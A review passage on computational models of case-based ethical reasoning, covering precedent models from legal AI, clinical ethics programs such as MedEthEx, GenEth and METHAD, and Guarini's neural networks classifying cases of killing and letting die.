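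Horty and Bench-Capon use the same strategy to defend fixed directions. They discuss an example of Prakken's in which hot weather favours jogging and wet weather favours staying at home, but weather that is both hot and wet favours jogging. They treat "hot and wet" as a third factor, so no factor has to change which outcome it favours. They also admit that the number of factors depends partly on the analyst. In an employment dispute, it may be enough to record that someone left her job, or it may matter whether she resigned.

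Treating combinations of facts as factors can in principle accommodate any example a particularist thinks of, but it makes precedents less useful. Ten facts can combine in 1,013 ways that involve more than one fact. If an analyst gave each combination its own factor, a new case that differed in even one fact would have several new factors, and hardly any precedent would constrain its outcome. Analysts therefore have to limit themselves to a few combinations. They also have to reread the old cases each time they refine a factor, and the records may not be detailed enough. If a hospital's record says only that the clinician made a promise, nobody can tell whether the refined factor was present.

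Intermediate factors can record the structure of the problem. The program treats the clinician's promise as a reason for secrecy only if it first decides that the promise was *binding*. The patient's lie counts against the promise being binding but has no direct bearing on disclosure, which is how most people would want it treated. A hospital can also have precedents about the intermediate question. Once a committee has decided that a promise obtained by fraud does not bind, later clinicians can use that decision in cases that have nothing to do with infections. CATO already organised its factors in a hierarchy, and *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) builds on a version of the reason model that also does.

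Bench-Capon has criticised models of this kind because different facts can establish the same intermediate factor with different strengths. A promise made at the bedside to a frightened patient may be a stronger reason for secrecy than a sentence about confidentiality on a registration form, though both may count as binding. If a precedent shows only that d1 and d2 outweigh "a binding promise", the promise in that case may have been the weaker kind. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) defend van Woerkom's models against Bench-Capon's criticism in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*. Designers can also record strength by degree, much as HYPO's dimensions did, but someone then has to decide how binding each promise was.

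*Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (2026) examines four models, with and without intermediate factors and degrees, and finds that all are monotonic, meaning that adding precedents or facts never withdraws a conclusion that the earlier ones supported. So if evidence of fraud would overturn a conclusion, these models cannot reach it until the record settles whether there was fraud. A court can insist on findings of fact before it decides, but a clinician cannot investigate every way in which a promise might be defective. By Timmons's standard, the clinician may rely on the promise until something gives cause for doubt. A model of this reasoning must be able to withdraw conclusions it has already drawn.

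### Precedents that conflict

The original reason model also assumes that earlier decision-makers respected each other's precedents. Real collections of cases seldom meet this assumption, and Horty and Bench-Capon note that people rarely find a theory that explains every case in a large one. Suppose a second clinician ignored the first and kept a secret because of the promise, in a case with d1, d2 and k1. The first precedent ranks {k1} below {d1, d2} and the second ranks it above, so the case base is inconsistent, and adding more cases cannot make it consistent. If a decision were permissible only when it left the case base consistent, clinicians could make no permissible decision, even in a case that had nothing to do with promises.

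Canavotto works out a solution that Horty had sketched, in which a new decision must not add inconsistencies to the case base, even if it already contains some. Canavotto proves that under this rule at least one decision is always permissible, so the precedents can never require a clinician both to disclose and to keep quiet.

Checking every pair of opposing reasons would take far too long. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs. Canavotto shows that it is enough to look for two kinds of precedent:

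- A *defeater* is a case that went the other way. The reason for the new decision was present in that case and lost, and the reason that beat it is present again now.
- A *supporter* is a case that went the same way, for all or part of the reason given now, in the face of at least all the opposing factors present now.

A decision is impermissible only if it has a defeater and no supporter. Checking this takes at most 150 comparisons when there are 50 precedents on each side.

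For a new patient with d1, d2 and k1, both outcomes have a defeater and a supporter, so the clinician may choose either. This is reasonable with one precedent on each side, but the model does not count precedents, so secrecy would still be permissible if 20 clinicians had disclosed and one had kept quiet. That one clinician's secrecy was impermissible at the time, but the precedent it set made secrecy permissible for everyone else.

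Courts can limit this damage because courts are ranked and their decisions are dated. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, add both features to a model of precedent, using the courts of England and Wales as their example. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and a court with the necessary power can overrule an earlier decision. A decision also loses its binding force if the court that made it did not know of a binding precedent. This last rule has a counterpart in ethics, since a clinician who had never heard of the first case deserves less deference than one who had considered it. But moral reasoning in general has no highest authority, and a more recent moral judgement is not always better.

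Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, ask how a program could explain the outcomes that conflicting precedents still force. They adapt an example from Canavotto about people who work abroad and want to change the country in which they pay income tax. The home country opposes the change. Two precedents conflict:

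1. A person had spent only one month abroad but had a permanent job there. The home country won because the stay was short.
2. A person had spent only one month abroad but had a permanent job and a bank account there. The person won because of the job.

The new person has spent one month abroad and has a permanent job there, but still owns a house at home. The precedents conflict on whether a short stay outweighs a job. If the court decided for the new person, it would also be ranking the job above a short stay and a house combined. The first precedent implies the opposite, and the second has no bearing on this ranking because nobody in that case owned a house at home. That would create a new inconsistency, so the court must decide for the home country.

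The program explains the result as a dispute that begins with some of the facts and adds more at each turn. The home country's side starts with the short stay. The person's side adds the job and relies on the second precedent. The home country's side then adds the house and relies on the first precedent, which leaves the person's side with no facts to reply with. If the person's side starts with the job, the home country's side answers with the short stay and the first precedent. The person's side has no reply, because the only remaining fact is the house, which helps the home country. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that the house is the main reason for the outcome. They prove that whenever the precedents force an outcome, the method produces an explanation for it and none for the opposite outcome.

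Someone could contest this explanation by objecting, for example, that the house is empty. But the explanation gives the house more weight than the precedents do. The home country won the first case without any house, because the court thought a short stay was enough. If that court was wrong, the house may be too weak a reason to make up the difference. The model only avoids adding to the conflict, so neither it nor the explanation can identify which precedent was mistaken. A judge may have no power to act on such a mistake, but two clinicians who discover that their hospital has treated similar patients differently would usually want to know who was right.

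### Precedents as presumptive arguments

In *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*, Luca Redondi (2026) argues that precedents in ethics contribute to defeasible arguments, which other arguments can overcome. Models designed for law are built to determine whether precedents strictly force an outcome, which Redondi thinks is the wrong question for ethics. Redondi works on logic and bioethics at Ruhr University Bochum and published the proposal in the proceedings of COMMA 2026, a conference on computational models of argument. An earlier abstract treated casuistry in bioethics as a dialogue game. It is listed among the publications of LoDEx, a research project on the logic of explaining duties and permissions.

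The legal models already contain some defeasibility. A stronger reason can defeat a rule such as {d1, d2} → disclose, as may happen when the patient threatens to abandon treatment. But the reason model does not allow a later clinician to reject the *ranking* that the first clinician's decision created, whereas Redondi would make the precedent itself less than binding.

The proposal has three parts: a sequent calculus that generates presumptive arguments from precedents, attacks between those arguments, and rules for deciding which arguments to accept. *Sequent-based logical argumentation* (Arieli and Straßer, 2015) had already set out a general framework with these parts.

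A sequent is an expression of the form "premises ⇒ conclusion", and a sequent calculus is a set of rules for deriving such expressions. When the conclusion is presumptive, the premises support it unless something interferes. Suppose a clinician faces a partner at risk, a refusal and a promise obtained by fraud, and that the hospital has one precedent for warning a partner and another for keeping a promise. The clinician could derive these arguments:

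A. The partner is at serious risk, the patient refuses to warn them, and an earlier clinician disclosed for those reasons ⇒ disclose.

B. The clinician promised secrecy, and an earlier clinician kept a secret because of a promise ⇒ keep the secret.

C. The patient lied to obtain the promise ⇒ the promise does not bind.

The next part determines which arguments attack each other. A and B have incompatible conclusions, so each attacks the other. C also attacks B, but by removing the connection between the promise and secrecy, without supporting disclosure. In Arieli and Straßer's framework, an attack is a rule that eliminates a derived sequent, whereas the rules of an ordinary calculus only produce more sequents.

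The third part is a method from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung for evaluating arguments solely by which ones attack which, regardless of what they are about. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and the set defends each member by attacking every argument that attacks it. The most cautious version starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds the arguments they defend, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add.

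Without C, the cautious method accepts neither A nor B, because they attack each other and no other argument defeats either one. A bolder method recognises two acceptable positions, one containing A and the other containing B. Once the lie is discovered, the cautious method accepts C, because nothing attacks it. It also accepts A, because C defeats B and so defends A, which means the clinician should disclose.

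This handles the fraudulent promise much better than fixed factors do, because the promise loses its force without anyone having to redefine k1 in advance or treat the lie as a reason to reveal the diagnosis. If C turned out to be false, B would regain its force. The method also lets people challenge a precedent without removing it from the records. If the first clinician had greatly overestimated the risk of infection, this could support an argument against relying on the first decision.

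However, a program that only matches reasons to precedents loses useful information. If the promise is genuine and C is unavailable, A and B are tied. But the clinician in the first case had also made a promise, and decided that the risk and the refusal mattered more. Under the reason model, that decision supports disclosure. The matching program treats the first case as no better a guide than one in which a promise outweighed a minor consideration. A good presumptive model should give A priority over B, perhaps by letting only A attack B, because the clinician in A's precedent had already weighed B's reason.

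The three-part structure does not by itself make precedents less binding. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues also use Dung's method, but only to explain outcomes that the precedents already force. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, use an approach that treats each legal precedent as an argument, and whether one attacks another depends on relevance and on a difference in outcome. Whether a precedent is presumptive depends on what may attack it. If a clinician can defeat A with any difference between the two patients, the precedent barely constrains the new decision. If only another precedent can defeat it, nothing will attack an error that all the precedents share, so the cautious method will always accept that error.

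Redondi's view of precedent is closer than the strict models are to what Winkler and Timmons describe, because a clinician can start from a settled case and still give it up for a good reason. But someone has to supply that reason, and C was available only because somebody had discovered the lie and seen that it mattered.

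## Rules learned from cases in clinical ethics

Models of precedent store decided cases and consult them for every new decision. A program can instead learn a general rule from the cases and apply it to new ones. Two groups have tried this in clinical ethics. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx and later GenEth, which learn rules that people can read. Lukas Meier and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built METHAD, which learns how strongly different considerations should influence a recommendation.

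### MedEthEx and the refused antibiotic

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a doctor recommends a treatment, a competent adult patient refuses it, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, assign the doctor three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm (nonmaleficence) and to do good (beneficence). Like W. D. Ross, they think any of these duties can give way to another. Ross relied on intuition to decide which should prevail, but they wanted a rule, partly because people tend to emphasise whichever duty suits their own interests.

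Each option receives a score on each duty, from −2 (strong violation) to +2 (strong satisfaction). In one case, a patient who understands the consequences refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, but these are unlikely to be severe.

| Option | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
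| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Difference (try again minus accept) | −3 | +2 | +2 |

After receiving the correct answers for four cases of this type, the program learned the following rule:

*Challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.*

If a, n and b are the scores for accepting the refusal on autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, the doctor should challenge it if and only if

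a < 2 and (n ≤ −1 or b = −2)

The man who refuses the antibiotic has a = 2, so the doctor should accept his decision. Suppose instead that he refused because he had confused the drug with one that once made him ill. His refusal would not be fully autonomous, so a would fall to 1. Because n is −1, the doctor should then try again. The same harm decides only the second case, so the rule lets a feature's weight vary between cases, as contextualists say it should.

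Accepting a refusal can score 1 or 2 on autonomy and 0, −1 or −2 on each of the other two duties, which makes 18 possible profiles. The rule gave the correct answer for all 14 that the program had not seen. These profiles are combinations of scores rather than further patients, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Anderson and Anderson took the correct answers from a single discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, although they believe that bioethicists in general would agree with those answers.

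To apply the rule, someone also has to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous. A doctor who suspects that a patient is frightened, or under pressure from his family, usually has to talk to him again to find out. But whether to do that is more or less the question the rule is supposed to settle. It would help to distinguish asking a patient about his reasons from trying to change his mind, but MedEthEx has only one option for both.

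### How GenEth finds a rule

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes GenEth, a program that builds the list in conversation with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a case, names the relevant features of each action and says which action is better. From this the program infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. It then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's to get a positive example, and does the reverse to get a negative one.

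GenEth learns from these examples by inductive logic programming, a technique for finding logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. It begins with a rule so general that it prefers every action to every other. This covers all the positive examples but also all the negative ones, so the program adds conditions until the rule excludes every negative example and still covers every positive one. The finished rule prefers action 1 to action 2 if at least one of its clauses is true, and each clause has the form

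Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ

where Δd is how much better action 1 does on a duty than action 2, and v is the smallest difference that the clause allows.

Sometimes two cases have identical scores but the ethicist gives them different verdicts. If both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in a way the scores do not capture, so the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale. The program can therefore detect that something unlabelled is missing, but a person has to work out what it is. The program cannot detect the gap if the ethicist overlooks the same feature in every case and the verdicts happen to agree.

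The program adds only as many conditions as the examples require, so its rules can cover far more cases than they should. In one of Anderson and Anderson's examples, a car must decide whether to take control from its driver. Six cases produced a rule with five clauses, two of which have only one condition each. An action is preferable under one if it better keeps the car in its lane, and under the other if it better prevents imminent harm to people.

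Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. The first clause ranks taking control higher because that would keep the car in its lane, but the other clause ranks leaving the driver in control higher because that would protect the child. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety, so the program could fit them all without adding the missing condition. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that such a small set of cases cannot cover everything, and expect more cases to refine the rule.

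Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions in a test of GenEth's rules. The questions covered medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%.

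The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area. But they had started with this dilemma in MedEthEx partly because they thought biomedical ethics had more consensus than other areas.

### METHAD's network

METHAD covers a wider range of clinical problems, from abortion to the withdrawal of treatment. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) based it on principlism, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four-principle approach to medical ethics. They considered casuistry and other approaches, but preferred principlism because it uses the same factors in every type of case, and a program can represent these as numbers.

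For each case, METHAD's user fills in up to 20 variables. Some cover how much an intervention might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, and what the risks are. Others cover the patient's capacity to decide, how well an advance directive fits the situation, and how much a relative knows about the patient's wishes. METHAD then outputs a number from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

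The program works out this number with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, multiplied by the weights of the connections, and an S-shaped function f turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

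new value of node i = f(w₁ᵢA₁ + w₂ᵢA₂ + …)

Here A₁ is the current value of node 1, and w₁ᵢ is the weight of its connection to node i. The program repeats this until the values settle.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the recommendation depends on the weights. Suppose only two nodes influence it: the expected benefit, with a weight of 0.6, and a competent patient's refusal, with a weight of −0.4. Both have a value of 1, and f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−5x)). The total is 0.2 and the output is 0.73, so the program recommends treating the patient against their will. If the refusal has a weight of −1, the total is −0.4 and the output is 0.12.

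METHAD finds its weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets of weights, keeps those whose results come closest to the verdicts recorded for 69 cases, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. The cases came from seven published collections, one of which Carson Strong co-wrote. When a collection did not suggest a solution, the project's ethicists entered the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely make.

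### How often METHAD agreed

Meier and colleagues tested the program by training it on two thirds of the cases and trying it on the rest. They did this for three different splits of the cases, training ten models on each split. They counted an output of at least 0.5 as a recommendation to intervene.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
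| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

Whether 75% is a good result depends on how often the recorded verdicts favoured treatment. If 70% of them did, a program that always recommended treatment would do almost as well. The figures for individual categories are also unreliable, particularly the one for mental health, which is based on three cases.

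METHAD's most interesting error concerned competent patients who refuse very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. Its outputs for treating these patients against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the correct answers. In most of the training cases, large benefits and small risks were paired with a recommendation to treat, and too few cases showed autonomy overriding those factors. Meier and colleagues added variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive, which reduced the error and probably helps explain the high score for refusals in the table.

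This was a sensible repair, but the team recognised the mistake only because they already believed that doctors should respect a competent refusal even if the patient will die. They used this general norm to correct what the program had learned from cases, in line with the Georgetown model of ethical reasoning. A team without this norm might have concluded that METHAD was working well.

### Objections to METHAD

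Meier and colleagues list 26 commentaries on the program on their project page, *METHAD*. Several question whether agreeing with committees is a good enough aim. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) compares METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training data include cancers that radiologists missed and later tests confirmed. Ethics has no such later test, so a program that learns only from committees can at best match them.

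Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that combining data from many committees might cancel out the errors of any one. This would reduce random errors but not errors that most committees share. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also doubt that patterns in textbook cases extend to controversial ones. Most people would accept a painful operation for a good chance of saving an adult's life, but it doesn't follow that a child should undergo three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life, which they take to be the question in the Charlie Gard case.

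They are more optimistic about transparency. A committee that disagreed with METHAD could see how much weight it had given to beneficence and explain why this patient's welfare should count for more. This would be a good use of the program even if METHAD were wrong. But a weight shows only how much a consideration counted, and the committee would still have to supply the reasons.

In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) object that many of the inputs are subjective, so two users could get different answers for the same patient. They also argue that METHAD is biased towards intervention because its scale has no neutral point. The program counts an output of exactly 0.5 as approval, but this will rarely matter. A range of outputs that meant "uncertain" would be more useful, since there is little moral difference between 0.49 and 0.51. They suggest that METHAD's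 emphasis on consequences is another source of the bias. This emphasis need not favour intervention, because the program also considers harms, which count against treatment. Still, the error about competent refusals was towards intervention, as they feared.

METHAD leaves out the principle of justice because countries distribute health care differently and philosophers disagree about what is fair. *Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) calls this a missed opportunity and argues that any such program has to address justice from the start. It also argues that the training data should come from the patients, families and communities affected by the decisions. Meier and colleagues have a reasonable defence, since a program that built in one country's priorities could mislead users elsewhere. But if two patients need the last intensive care bed, METHAD could recommend treatment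 for both, and its users would have to notice that it had not accounted for the shortage.

The ethicist Aurelia Sauerbrei and two colleagues made a more basic criticism, calling METHAD an example of "technical sweetness". They meant that its makers had been drawn to an attractive technical problem without first explaining why ethical decisions needed such a tool. Meier and colleagues had suggested using METHAD to train students and to give informal guidance in cases that would never reach a committee. In their reply to Sauerbrei, they separated criticism of how they had developed METHAD from the question of whether anyone should use such systems. By 2026, Meier's own answer to that question was that people should keep making the real decisions for now.

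### Chatbots and competent refusal

That answer comes from *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026), which compares METHAD with chatbots. The paper discusses a 2023 test in which Vasiliki Rahimzadeh and co-authors asked ChatGPT about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section, although a complication puts her and the baby at risk. ChatGPT organised its answer around the same four principles and did not recommend either course of action.

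Meier thinks that it handled beneficence and justice well but made serious mistakes about autonomy. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her wishes to protect only her is ethically equivalent to overriding them to protect the baby as well. In Meier's view, preventing harm may outweigh autonomy only in the second case. That view is disputed, and English courts have held that a competent woman may refuse a caesarean even if her baby will die. But the two situations differ, and an adviser should be able to explain how.

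ChatGPT and METHAD therefore both had trouble with competent refusal, although they work very differently. One test from 2023 is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and Meier warns against assuming that later models share the faults of earlier ones. Meier's comparison of the two designs has dated less. A chatbot accepts a case described in ordinary language and gives reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer. METHAD's weights can be inspected, but it gives no argument. Meier would like a tool that gives both a definite judgement and a verbal justification.

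### What counts as a case in clinical practice

Clinical ethicists often start discussing a case before anyone knows what the question is. In moral case deliberation, for example, a facilitator helps a group of health professionals discuss a moral problem that one of them has met at work. They establish what happened and how each person sees it, and may reformulate the question as they do so. Supporters hope that repeated discussions will help hospitals learn from experience. Critics ask what standard anyone could use to tell whether the conclusions are justified.

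*Understanding What Clinical Ethical Cases Are* (Saso-Baudaux, Henry and colleagues, 2026) compares what counts as a case under different methods of clinical ethics. It was written by a Canadian working group, and 21 of its 25 authors are clinical ethicists. They identified nine families of methods, including casuistry and principlism. Principlists describe a case as a dilemma between incompatible duties. Narrative approaches treat it as a story that began long before the ethicist arrived, and feminist approaches emphasise relationships and power. Hermeneutic approaches, which focus on how people interpret their situation, treat the case as the sum of the participants' changing perspectives. If the hermeneutic view is right, there is no fixed set of facts for a program to encode.

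Saso-Baudaux and colleagues also compared these theories with their own work. Some members of the group avoid the word "case" because it sounds medical, and prefer "situation" or "request". A request usually reaches an ethicist from one person, whose account may leave out what others think. Before a consultation begins, the ethicist has to work out whether the problem is ethical at all, or mainly about law or professional rules. The group finds that casuistry and principlism offer little detail on how to come to understand a situation. Their review shows that these ethicists do a lot of work before they have anything they could enter into MedEthEx or METHAD. It cannot show that other methods lead to better decisions, because it is not exhaustive and relies on the experience of volunteer participants.

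### What the coding leaves out

One of Meier and colleagues' examples concerns a ten-year-old with leukaemia. The parents want to stop chemotherapy, which has severe side effects but is very effective, and the child's prognosis is good. METHAD recommends continuing, and the human ethicists agree. This is probably the right answer to the question the program received, but a consultation would also need to find out why the parents want to stop.

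One family might oppose chemotherapy because they watched a relative die after months of it, and another because they misunderstood how long the side effects would last. An ethicist who knew the reason could discuss it with them. METHAD would treat both families identically if they gave the same answers, because its questions cover the patient's preferences and how well a surrogate understands them, but not how anyone came to hold their view.

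The entered values also leave out the relationships between the people involved. A nurse may think the child is suffering more than the oncologist admits but be afraid to say so. HCPLive (2026), a medical news site, reports that requests for ethics consultations come most often from nurses and junior doctors, and that many reflect poor communication between teams more than ethical disagreement. Saso-Baudaux and colleagues add that the people whose voices matter most can be hard to find because they fear sanctions. If the oncologist enters the values for pain and quality of life, the nurse's doubts will not affect the recommendation.

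METHAD can evaluate whether to continue the chemotherapy, but not whether better treatment for nausea would make the parents willing to go on. Someone would have to think of that option and enter it as a new intervention. MedEthEx has the same limitation, since its doctor can only accept the refusal or try again. Mediators hope that other options will emerge when the parties talk. Good reasoners also look for them on their own, as one of Ashley and Keefer's graduate students did when considering a false medical report.

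Designers could add more questions, and Meier and colleagues recognise that this may be necessary. In their example, a program with no question about reduced quality of life would learn to recommend excruciating treatment to gain one more year of life. But each extra question makes the program slower to use, and 69 cases are already few for learning 54 weights.

Other cases never enter the data. Clinical consultations are confidential, and a family may not want theirs published even without names. Textbook authors choose from the rest and prefer cases that teach something. Saso-Baudaux and colleagues worry that the emphasis on striking examples hides more ordinary problems. METHAD may therefore have learned more about dramatic conflicts than about, say, a patient whom tired staff have gradually stopped consulting.

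Access to every hospital's records would not fully solve this. The clinical ethicist Krohmal points out in *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education* that a single consultation often involves several issues, and that staff who have just attended a talk about restraints will request more consultations about restraints. A program that learned from such records would partly learn which issues had recently caught staff's attention.

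### Whether a learned rule is still contextualist

Anderson and Anderson roughly follow the order that Earl Winkler recommends, starting with cases on which people agree and working towards a modest principle for one area of life. Their method also resembles John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people generalise from their judgements about cases, test the result on further cases and revise it. Jonathan Dancy would object that GenEth fixes whether each feature counts for or against an action by assigning a duty to maximise or minimise it. Winkler requires only that a feature's weight can vary, which the rule about refusals allows.

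The rule about refusals may not even go beyond the cases. Suppose that less autonomy, more harm and more lost benefit can only strengthen the argument for challenging a refusal. Four well-chosen precedents then settle all 18 profiles by a fortiori reasoning:

| Refusal | Harm from accepting it | Benefit lost | Decision | Profiles settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Severe | Severe | Accept | All 9 with a fully autonomous refusal |
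| Not fully autonomous | None | Some | Accept | 2 more, with no harm and little or no lost benefit |
| Not fully autonomous | Some | None | Challenge | 6 more, with any harm |
| Not fully autonomous | None | Severe | Challenge | The last one |

These may not be the four cases MedEthEx learned from, but if people agreed about these four, a contextualist could accept every verdict the rule gives and treat the rule as a summary of the precedents. By contrast, none of the six cases behind GenEth's driving rule settles what to do about the child in the road. John Horty's reason model would leave the decision open, but GenEth's rule gives two answers. A rule that fits every known case can still be wrong about situations those cases don't settle, so a contextualist should trust it only as far as the cases support it.

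Anderson and Anderson favor explicit rules mainly because people can check them. They argue that a list of examples could never cover everything a machine might do, so its designers need a general statement of which actions are better. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, by contrast, thought it nearly impossible to define some professional principles by stating conditions. Both views are plausible, because three duties in one kind of dilemma are much easier to capture in rules than a whole professional code.

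GenEth also records which cases led to each clause. If someone challenges a decision, users can trace it to a clause and then to the cases behind that clause, and argue about whether the new case is really similar. This meets the demand for contestable reasons better than METHAD does, because METHAD keeps its cases only as 54 weights. The driving rule shows the benefit, since anyone who reads its five clauses carefully can find the conflict before a car has to act on them.

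Anderson and Anderson rely on consensus among ethicists to judge whether the verdicts behind a rule were right, since checking the rule cannot show this. They expect people to agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. They think a machine should not act at all where ethicists disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but it would exclude many of the cases that hospitals send to ethics committees, because staff often ask for help when they cannot agree.

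## Classifiers and language models that judge from example cases

GenEth and METHAD learned from cases that people had already turned into scores. A neural network can also learn to classify cases in a way that nobody has stated as a rule, and Jonathan Dancy once cited this in defence of particularism. Critics had asked how anyone could learn to tell right from wrong if no principles connected one wrong act with the next. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how this is possible, since their designers give them a procedure for learning but no moral rules.

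Some systems are trained on example cases and then judge new cases without retrieving the examples. Others store the examples and give the relevant ones to a language model, much as a lawyer presents precedents to a judge.

### Jack and Jill

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion on a small network that classified cases of killing and letting die. According to *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007), Guarini trained it on 22 cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and thereby saves innocent lives, which Guarini labelled permissible. In another, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, which he labelled impermissible. The network then classified 38 further cases fairly well, but it could acquire a bias against men or women unless Jack and Jill did exactly the same things in the training cases. A child would be unlikely to conclude from these stories that the killer's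 name mattered, but the network had no information about the world beyond its examples, so the experimenter had to balance them.

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that non-trivial classification might be possible without principles, but that *re*classification was more problematic. People often reconsider one case after comparing it with another. For example, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) asks readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who needs to use their kidneys for nine months and will die if disconnected. Thomson argues that if they may disconnect themselves, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, because in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another.

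Suppose a reader accepts the verdict about the violinist but has always rejected abortion after rape. The reader can change either verdict, or keep both by arguing that disconnecting the violinist is letting die and abortion is killing. To choose sensibly, the reader needs to judge how much that difference matters, and could look for pairs of cases that differ only in this respect. The reader would learn a general point about killing and letting die from such a pair, even if it has exceptions. Guarini's network could do none of this. Wallach reports that it could not work out a principle or give a rationale for its answers, so someone else would have to decide which verdict to change and then retrain it.

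Dancy could reply that a pair of cases helps the reader *see* the difference without having to turn it into a principle. This may be true of people, but it doesn't help a network that learns what matters from its labels alone.

### What the network had learned

In a later article, Guarini examined the inner workings of a larger version of the network, which he trained on 59 cases and tested on 267. Each case combined Jack and Jill, an act of killing or allowing to die, and one or more of 14 motives and consequences. The network received the case one phrase at a time and kept a running representation of it in 24 "hidden" units, which lie between the input and the output. Its target output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. It learned much better when training required a judgement after every phrase than when it required one only at the end.

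Guarini gave the network cases like Thomson's. He labelled it permissible to let someone die to free oneself from an imposed burden, but impermissible to kill for the same purpose. The training set had four cases of each kind, the test set had 33 cases, and the network classified all of them as he intended.

The hidden units told a more complicated story. Their 24 values can serve as coordinates, which makes every case a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini measured how close a case was to a group of cases by its Mahalanobis distance from the group's average:

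D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the case, μ is the average of the group, and S measures how widely the group spreads in each direction. By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible.

Guarini's explanation is that killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in favour at both stages, but freedom is the stronger of the two in the hidden units and the weaker at the output. Two further tests support this. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had never seen that sentence without a motive or consequence. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept the freedom from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. He concludes that the network contains implicit contributory standards, which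 fix whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much.

Such standards leave plenty of room for context. Planning a killing usually makes it worse, as when bank robbers plan to shoot tellers who offer no resistance. But Guarini suggests that careful planning may make killing less wrong in a just war of self-defence, because it keeps the violence under control. In both examples the killing still counts against the act. Guarini therefore defends a position between Dancy's and strict generalism. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* adds the objection that Dancy's view may not explain why analogies vary in strength.

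The evidence against Dancy is weaker than it appears. Guarini argues mainly against a stronger holism than Dancy's, one that treats "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole. The network also reflects the verdicts that Guarini chose. If he had included Dancy's example of a boy who squashes worms for fun, it might have learned that pleasure can count for or against an act.

The choice of distance measure can also affect the result. Suppose cases vary along a single line, and a new case lies 4 units from the average permissible case and 2 units from the average impermissible one. If the standard deviation is 4 for the permissible cases and 0.5 for the impermissible ones, the Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4. The new case counts as closer to the permissible cases, mainly because they vary more. Guarini accepts that another measure might give a different result.

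Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, also accepts that the network cannot offer reasons to itself or anyone else. He proposes that a separate process could construct arguments from the similarities the network finds between cases. If those arguments conflicted with the network's quick verdict on a case, the process would have grounds for reclassifying the case.

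### Delphi's verdicts on everyday life

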